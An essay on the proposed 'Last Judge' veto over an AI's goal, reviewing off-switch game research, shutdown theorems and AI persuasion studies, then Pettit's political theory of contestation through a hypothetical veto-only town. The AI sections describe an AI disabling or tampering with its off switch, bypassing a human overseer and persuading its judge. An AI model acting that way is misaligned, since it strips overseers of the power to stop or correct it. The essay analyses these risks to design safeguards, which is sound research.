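A post on the online forum LessWrong, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that developers would still urgently need to work out what goal to give the AI, because this safeguard might not work. Reckless developers might remove it because they were sure their goal was right. Careful developers might disable it after several refusals because they thought it was faulty and feared that a rival would launch something worse.

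The post mainly considers a version in which the judge is an improved mind that the AI's designers derive from an ordinary person. This might solve the problem of the judge from 1800, but if the designers misunderstand how to improve a human mind, they may build that error into both the AI's goal and the judge who is supposed to catch it. In one of the post's scenarios, the improved mind knows it is not really human. It sees that the goal is bad but approves the launch because it feels too uncomfortable to overrule humans. An ordinary judge would avoid this failure but might not understand the goal well enough to see what was wrong with it.

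A working judge could even increase the danger if the designers have a terrible goal, because it could catch malfunctions that would have stopped them from achieving it. The post does not oppose having a judge. It compares one to a seat belt, which helps a sane driver but endangers someone who thinks it makes every crash safe.

### The off-switch game

Yudkowsky's judge can protect people only if the AI leaves her switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would have a reason to leave such a switch alone. In their model, the AI wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It has a plan worth U to the human, and U may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide.

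A human who always judges correctly approves the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so she gets the larger of U and 0 every time. Writing E for the average over everything the AI thinks possible, this gives:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of asking her. The right side is the best the AI can do alone, when it must act or switch off without knowing U. Asking is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

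Suppose the AI thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20.

| What the AI does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts regardless | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Asks a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Asks a judge who is wrong 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 | 3.2 |
| Asks a judge who flips a coin | 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 | −1 |

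The coin-flipping judge does better than an AI that always acts, but worse than having no AI. With these numbers, asking the judge is the best choice if the judge is wrong less than about 43 percent of the time.

The AI has less reason to ask the judge as it becomes more confident. If it is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 8.5, while asking a judge who is wrong 20 percent of the time is worth 7.4. Acting without asking is worth more once the AI's confidence passes about 89 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But an AI that overestimates its own judgment or underestimates the judge's would also act without asking a competent adult.

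The game also assumes that the AI and the human want the same thing. Suppose instead that an AI gains 10 whenever its plan goes ahead, whatever happens to people. If a perfect judge would approve the plan 60 percent of the time, the AI can expect to gain 6 by asking her and 10 by bypassing her. A Last Judge matters most in this case, but the AI has no reason within the game to obey her.

### When the AI knows more than the judge

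In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI may do better by not asking the human, even if it shares her goals and she never makes an avoidable mistake.

In their example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

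| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses if she has version 1.0, because she would lose 1 on average by running unknown code, and approves if she has version 2.0. The average payoff is 1. But the AI can instead run code for 1.0 without asking, since the worst result is a loss of 1, and ask only about code for 2.0. She then knows that any code it asks about is for 2.0, so she can prevent every crash. The average payoff rises to 1.75, although she loses her veto in half of the cases.

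If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and get 2 on average. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal when the AI can pass on everything it has observed. A Last Judge could not take in everything an AI knew about the future of the world, so she would be closer to the woman who has to guess.

Telling her somewhat more can leave her with fewer decisions to veto. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she knows only the first digit of her version number, it is best for the AI always to ask her. If she knows the full number, it is better for the AI to run one type of code without asking, so that a question tells her she is dealing with the riskier type, which she can now judge well. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which letting the AI send more messages reduced how often it should ask.

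These results cover a single decision in which the AI can ask the human without penalty. The AI bypasses the human to raise her payoff, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. Someone who values making the decision herself might prefer a payoff of 1 and keeping her veto.

### Whether an AI would leave the switch alone

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) refines the earlier conditions for deference. It finds that an AI serving a fully rational human never disables the switch, but that when her rationality is limited, the AI will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

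The AI must also need the human's answer. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a hindrance to almost any goal, notes that an AI with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its switch, use that source and then decide. This is a particular problem for a Last Judge, because an AI able to predict humanity's considered wishes could probably also predict one person's verdict and would learn little from hearing it.

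*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can change the chance that someone presses their off button. Suppose an AI expects to do good worth 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it stops. There is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button, and the AI can reduce this to 10 percent by tampering. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 and tampering is worth 9, so it tampers. Even a well-intentioned AI has this reason to prevent a shutdown if it expects to do more good by running.

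The theorem assumes that the AI does not count tampering itself as a loss. If it counted tampering as a loss of more than 4, it would leave this button alone. But a fixed aversion might not be enough when the future of humanity is at stake. An AI that expects to do better switched off would make the opposite error and press the button itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore requires that an AI neither block its shutdown nor cause it, and still do useful work in the meantime.

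### Persuading the judge

An AI that does not tamper with the switch may still influence the person holding it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policies in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

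The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI that beat them. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad goals could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

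In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up in ordinary use. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Since chatbots cannot force people into such conversations, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise sees no evidence that the large effects in studies carry over to the real world.

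Unlike a voter, a Last Judge has to examine the case for the AI. If the AI presents that case, the 21-point result is closer to her situation than the 1-point result. She would probably be more careful than someone in an online study, and the decision would matter far more to her than an economic policy would. But the AI would also know far more than she did about the subject she was judging.

She may also argue back less than she would with a person. In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in persuading a machine. A judge who can only say yes or no may see even less point, because she cannot get the plan changed by winning the argument.

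Some safeguards have evidence behind them:

- **Slowing the AI down.** Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest limiting it to short messages at human speed.
- **Waiting.** In their follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A judge could wait before deciding, though she might also forget facts she needed.
- **Disclosing the AI's aim.** *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.
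- **Requiring accuracy and hearing a reply.** Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that an AI was much worse at spreading conspiracy theories when they told it to use only accurate information. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs it had created.

These experiments used AI systems that followed the researchers' instructions. An AI trying to deceive the judge might ignore an instruction to be accurate, and even an accurate account could mislead her by leaving things out. Nobody could look at a whole predicted future, so someone or something must choose which parts she sees. If the AI chooses, she may approve a future without seeing its worst parts.

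More judges would make persuasion harder. If the AI had an independent 48 percent chance of persuading each of five skeptical judges, it would persuade all five less than 3 percent of the time. In practice, the same arguments would probably persuade several of them. Requiring all five to agree would also let any one of them block a good future, much as any deputy could block the Polish Sejm.

### Recent proposals for a final refusal

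*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step the AI either acts alone or asks for oversight, and in the simplest version a human then permits the action or shuts the AI down. The AI learns from rewards when to ask, so its deference does not depend on being unsure what people want. The aim is to let the AI act alone on safe steps while people keep control over dangerous ones.

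This could solve the problem of the overconfident AI, but only if the learned habit holds in new situations. *The Veto Variable* discusses a related argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown. Developers can test whether the habit holds on ordinary tasks, but they cannot test it under the real conditions of a decision about the whole future.

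The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Yudkowsky's essay, wants people to be able to refuse much earlier. Its "Off switch and halt" plan aims to prevent an AI takeover by stopping development before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. People could then refuse without relying on a superintelligence to leave a switch alone or describe its plans honestly. If the halt covered every serious developer, refusing would also not leave the decision to a less careful rival. But governments would have to agree on the halt and keep enforcing it, whereas Yudkowsky's judge has to decide only once.

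## Is the power to refuse a form of self-government?

A person who can refuse plans for her future but cannot make them has some control over what happens to her. Philosophers disagree about whether that control amounts to self-government. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has explained how people can control a government by challenging its decisions, and both defenders and critics of the power to refuse can draw on his work.

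### Freedom from another's will

Pettit follows Roman writers in holding that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes with him, because the slave can do as he likes only while his master stays kind. He would count as free if freedom were just the absence of interference. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. A wife or an employee can suffer it too, if a husband or employer could make her life miserable but chooses not to.

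One person can also interfere with another without dominating them. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, gives the example of someone who spends too much on weekend trips abroad. She hands a friend her passport and tells him to return it only with a week's notice. When he refuses to give it back on a Friday evening, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

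Pettit applies the same test to the state. A benevolent despot could protect his subjects from one another and pass fair laws, but he would still dominate them. A state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. If they do, someone who loses a zoning decision can regard it as bad luck and has no reason to resent it as the act of a hostile will.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit changed his definition of domination from arbitrary interference to uncontrolled interference. Roussin (2013), in *La république au secours de la démocratie*, explains that the word "arbitrary" had caused some confusion, because a state might have good justifications for its acts without being under its citizens' control. Pettit's book also sets three conditions for popular control. Each citizen must have a comparable role in it, it must not depend on the rulers' goodwill,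 and it must keep private interests from taking over policy. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of the book, Pettit (2012) adds that people's influence counts as control only if it pushes the government in a direction they find acceptable, rather than making policy change course at random.

### Authors and editors

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) argues that a government can fail its people in two ways. It can overlook a policy supported by considerations everyone accepts as relevant, or it can adopt one that serves only a faction. Elections help with the first problem, because candidates compete to find policies that people will support. Contestation helps with the second by giving people the power to challenge decisions in courts, before ombudsmen, in the press or on the streets. Pettit compares voters to authors and challengers to editors. In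 his reading of Polybius, Rome's consuls were the authors, and the Senate and tribunes were the editors.

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, distinguishes three kinds of control. A newspaper editor has interventional control when she rejects or amends an article, inhibitory control when writers avoid what they expect her to reject, and virtual control when she prints an article unchanged but would have stepped in if it had been bad.

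Pettit wants citizens to be both authors and editors. People who could only challenge decisions might get rid of policies that served a faction, but they could not make anyone look for policies the government had missed. By his own standard, they would not have a full democracy. Roussin reads the 2012 book as saying that elections are necessary but not sufficient for effective popular control. In a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) gives elections a more modest purpose, noting that they may not select the best candidates but will commit everyone to the freedoms that contestation needs. He still lists regular elections of legislators and executives as a standard part of popular control.

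### How contestation differs from a veto

A veto holder can stop a decision, whereas a challenger can only start a process in which someone else decides. White (2014), in *What Kind of Democracy Should We Want?*, describes how disability campaigners in Britain opposed a welfare bill in 2012. The House of Lords voted for significant amendments, arguably in part because of their campaign. The government then invoked the House of Commons' special authority over money, and the Commons overrode the Lords, so the campaigners' success in one chamber did not change the law. Pettit would not count such a hearing as enough, because he says challengers need some prospect of success before an impartial judge.

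His comparison with editors makes contestation sound stronger than it usually is. A newspaper editor can reject an article on her own authority, but a citizen who thinks a law unjust has to persuade a court or enough of the public.

In other ways, a challenger can do more than a veto holder. She can demand that officials explain a decision and ask them to amend it. She can often act alone, while a Swiss voter who dislikes a law needs a majority to agree with her. But she has to give reasons. Pettit's kind of contestation works by argument, so it requires considerations that everyone accepts as relevant, a government that discloses its reasons, and enough trust for people to accept a judge's verdict. A veto needs none of these. Swiss voters can reject a law without explaining why, which helps people who distrust the judges or cannot match the government's experts in a debate.

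### The power to say no

In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the American philosopher and economist Karl Widerquist describes freedom as the power to say no, by which he means the effective power to refuse to work with or for other people. Someone who owns nothing lacks this power. The law keeps her from farming or building on land that others own, so she has to serve some owner or go hungry. She may be able to choose between employers, but she cannot refuse them all. Widerquist proposes an unconditional income, large enough to live on, that would let her do so. He therefore wants people to have a decent fallback when they refuse, as well as the right to refuse.

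John Locke argued that people are naturally free and equal, and that nobody may rule them without their consent. If consent makes rule legitimate, the power to refuse is essential, because agreement means little from someone who could not have said no.

Pettit agrees that a state should not impose an alien will on its citizens, but he thinks consent is the wrong way to prevent this. If every law needed everyone's consent, each citizen would have a veto over everything the state did, which he dismisses as infeasible. If people consent only once, to the system as a whole, they can consent to their own domination. A foreigner who wanted to live in ancient Rome might agree to become a slave there, and would then be at his master's mercy. Staying in a state doesn't show that people consent to it either, since they may have nowhere else to go.

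A defender of consent can answer that a continuing veto avoids the problem of the slave contract, because people who can refuse each new decision have not signed away their future freedom. But this answer holds only if each decision leaves them able to refuse the next one.

The infeasibility objection is harder to answer. It does not apply to a veto held by a majority, but such a veto does not give each person the power to refuse. If most of my neighbors accept a road through my garden, my vote against it does not block it.

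The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar objection to Pettit in a review of *On the People's Terms* (Estlund 2014), calling it the problem of the wrong controller. In a country of millions, each citizen's share of control is tiny, so the state's power over her is subject to "our" control but hardly to hers. Pettit replies that she cannot reasonably ask for more than an equal share, because a greater share would let her dominate others. This is a good argument for equality, but Estlund seems right that it does not show how she escapes the group's power. He suggests that an equal share might instead help to justify that power.

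### Control without participation

Pettit's critics object that his theory gives ordinary people too little to do. In the 2004 essay, he argued for taking some decisions away from elected politicians, concluding, "No democratization without depoliticization." He wanted electoral commissions to draw district boundaries, for example, because politicians would draw them to suit themselves. He also wanted a commission to guide criminal sentencing, because politicians can end up competing to sound harsh after one horrific crime by an offender who had received a light sentence. Unelected courts and tribunals would hear citizens' challenges.

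John McCormick, who proposed a modern tribunate for the United States, objects that apart from elections, most of Pettit's means of control belong to small groups, which he sees as a sign that modern republicans fear the masses. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati argues that Pettit's appeal to impartiality hides a deep doubt that citizens and their representatives can make considered judgments about the common good. Roussin (2013) adds in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie ?* that when unelected experts do most of the contesting, they may be contesting democracy itself.

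Pettit accepted some of this criticism in *On the People's Terms*. He withdrew the word "depoliticization" as unfortunate and put more weight on citizens who watch the government and resist it. He also held that citizens should be able to revise the constitutional limits on their power. He still expects groups concerned with, say, prisons or the environment to keep watch for everyone else, which is realistic because nobody has time to watch everything. Roussin thinks the concessions are limited, because Pettit still values political participation only as a means to freedom from domination. His critics in the participatory tradition think people exercise their freedom by making decisions together, whatever the outcome.

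A deeper argument against counting the power to refuse as self-government is that a people governs itself only if it sets its own ends. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl defend a version of this idea. Skeptics object that political decisions are not up to any one citizen; each merely has a say. Lovett and Zuehl reply that citizens can be joint authors of their political affairs, just as two friends who write a song together are both its authors even though neither controlled every line. A producer who could only reject their finished songs might greatly influence the album, but he would not count as a songwriter.

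A skeptic can reply that a large population cannot write anything. Pettit uses a puzzle about voting to argue that people should not govern by regular referendum. Here is a version with three equal groups of voters and three questions.

| | Build new houses? | If we build houses, must we build a school? | Build a school? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | No | No |
| Group B | No | Yes | No |
| Group C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
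| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's answers are consistent, but different majorities want the houses, insist that houses require a school, and refuse the school. A small council could notice the contradiction and reconsider. Pettit argues that a whole electorate is too large and loosely organized to do this, so it should act mainly through representatives.

The puzzle also counts against popular vetoes, because voters who accept or refuse measures one at a time can produce the same contradiction. It shows that someone has to combine policies into a coherent whole, but not that this person should be beyond the voters' control. Citizens who elect their representatives still help decide what the government proposes.

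In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg asks whether we can defend democracy without ideals such as collective self-determination, which he thinks face insurmountable objections. If we can, it would not matter that blocking decisions is not the same as making them. But a bare veto would still be a problem for a defense based on dispersing power, because it leaves all the power to propose in one place.

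### A town that may only refuse

In a hypothetical river town of 4,000 people, a planning office that the residents did not choose and cannot dismiss draws up every plan for the town's future. The residents vote on each plan and can refuse as many as they like, but they may not change a plan or write their own.

Suppose they judge plans correctly and the best plan they could write themselves would be worth 60 to them. The table shows what they end up with in four situations.

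| Plan on offer | If they refuse | No veto | Veto | Veto and the right to draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (90) | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Dull (35) | 30 | 35 | 35 | 60 |
| Ruinous (−80) | 30 | −80 | 30 | 60 |
| Ruinous (−80) | −70, because the flood wall is failing | −80 | −70 | 60 |

The veto is worth 110 when the plan is ruinous and the town can carry on as it is. It is worth only 10 when the flood wall is failing, and nothing in the other two cases.

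If the plans are always excellent, the residents approve every one and live well. Pettit imagines a similar case, in which a committee governs a whole country and always decides on grounds that everyone accepts as relevant. He says the committee would still dominate the citizens, because nothing forces it to decide that way. The town is in a better position, since the office cannot impose a plan on it. But unlike the traveler with her passport, the residents did not give the instructions, and they cannot replace the office. Pettit also considers a state run by a robot with no will of its own, designed to do whatever citizens wish. He doubts that it could keep up with changes in what people want, and adds that unless people can decide whether to keep it, later generations will live under the will of those who installed it. The planning office raises the same problem, because the residents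 can refuse its plans but cannot remove it.

A defender of the veto might compare the town to a patient, who can refuse any operation but usually cannot make a surgeon perform one he thinks is wrong for her. Few people would say that this stops her from running her own life. But the patient also decides what she wants her health for, so she can accept an operation that will let her climb mountains again and refuse one that would leave her unable to sing. The town has no separate way to decide what kind of place it wants to be, because the office makes every plan for its future.

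This matters more when the plans are mediocre. Suppose most residents would love a boatyard, but each year the office offers them another car park that is slightly better than nothing, and they freely accept it. On a simple consent theory, they have no complaint. Pettit would say that the office has overlooked what the residents would support, and those who see self-government as authorship would say that the residents have had no part in choosing the town's direction. Both objections seem right, because accepting each plan is not the same as deciding how the town should develop.

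When the flood wall is failing, even the residents' consent is doubtful. If the office let the wall decay so that they would accept its plan, their consent counts for little more than consent given to a robber. If the river did the damage, the office has not threatened anyone, but the residents still depend on it. Estlund makes a related point about a world overrun with gangs. Everyone there will be under some gang's power through no single gang's fault, but that does not justify any gang's power. Widerquist's approach suggests repairing the wall before holding the vote, so that the residents can refuse without risking a flood.

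The residents could also have the right to demand alternatives. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to them, and refusing leaves them with 30. If they must take the one plan they are offered, they get 50 on average. A veto raises this to 54.5. If they can pick the best of three plans from independent teams, the average is 75, and the right to refuse all three adds only about 0.2. In this example, choosing between plans is worth far more than being able to refuse a single one, though the veto would matter more if all three plans could be ruinous.

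How much residents gain from being offered alternatives depends on who writes them. An office that wants a car park can offer it alongside two hopeless plans. The residents could prevent this by saying what an alternative must include, such as a boatyard. But then they are helping to decide what the plan contains, so they have some directive power.

### Whether a bare veto is worth keeping

The town does not govern itself in Pettit's sense or in the sense of joint authorship, but it may still have good reason to keep its veto. The best reason is that the veto protects against the worst plans, and the main drawback is that residents will sometimes refuse good ones. Suppose that one plan in 50 would leave the town 400 worse off than refusing it, and the other 49 would each leave it 40 better off. Suppose also that residents refuse the bad plan half the time and refuse one good plan in ten.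 Over 50 plans, the veto prevents an average loss of 200 but gives up an average gain of 196, so it is barely worth having.

But the office can propose a good plan again after a refusal, whereas the residents may never be able to undo a ruinous one. If the office can offer each refused plan once more, and the residents judge it afresh, the loss from blocked improvements falls to about 20, plus the loss from delay. The residents now have to catch a ruinous plan twice, but the veto still saves them 100. So the case for a veto is strongest where mistaken refusals are easy to correct and mistaken approvals are not. It is weaker where delay is dangerous, as with the flood wall.

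These figures leave out everyone who lives elsewhere. If the residents refuse new houses, the refusal also harms people who would have moved in but had no vote. Pettit argues in *Dispersing Power within the State* against the general complaint that dividing power creates too many veto points and leads to gridlock. He may be right about states, but the town has only one proposer, so nobody else can offer a compromise when that proposer and the residents are deadlocked.

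A veto also affects how officials treat people. Pettit wants citizens to be able to look one another in the eye without fear or deference. An official who needs the residents' agreement has a reason to explain himself and to listen, even if they nearly always agree. This benefit disappears if everyone knows that refusing would do the residents too much harm, and asking for their approval might then seem more insulting than not asking.

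The residents could also use their veto to bargain for directive power as well as a better plan, by refusing every plan until the office lets them elect the planners. This would work only if they could tolerate the reversion for longer than the office could go without a plan, but people without a veto do not have this option.

The veto also makes its holders partly responsible for what they let through. Pettit says an editor who could have stopped an article shares responsibility for it equally with its author. This seems too harsh for people who can only refuse. Suppose the office proposes a new flood wall that will push the water into the next village, and the residents' only other choice is to let their own streets flood. If they approve the wall, they are responsible for preferring it to a flood at home, but not for the lack of a wall that would have spared both places, since they had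 no way to propose one. The office can still deflect the villagers' anger by telling them that the residents voted for the wall.
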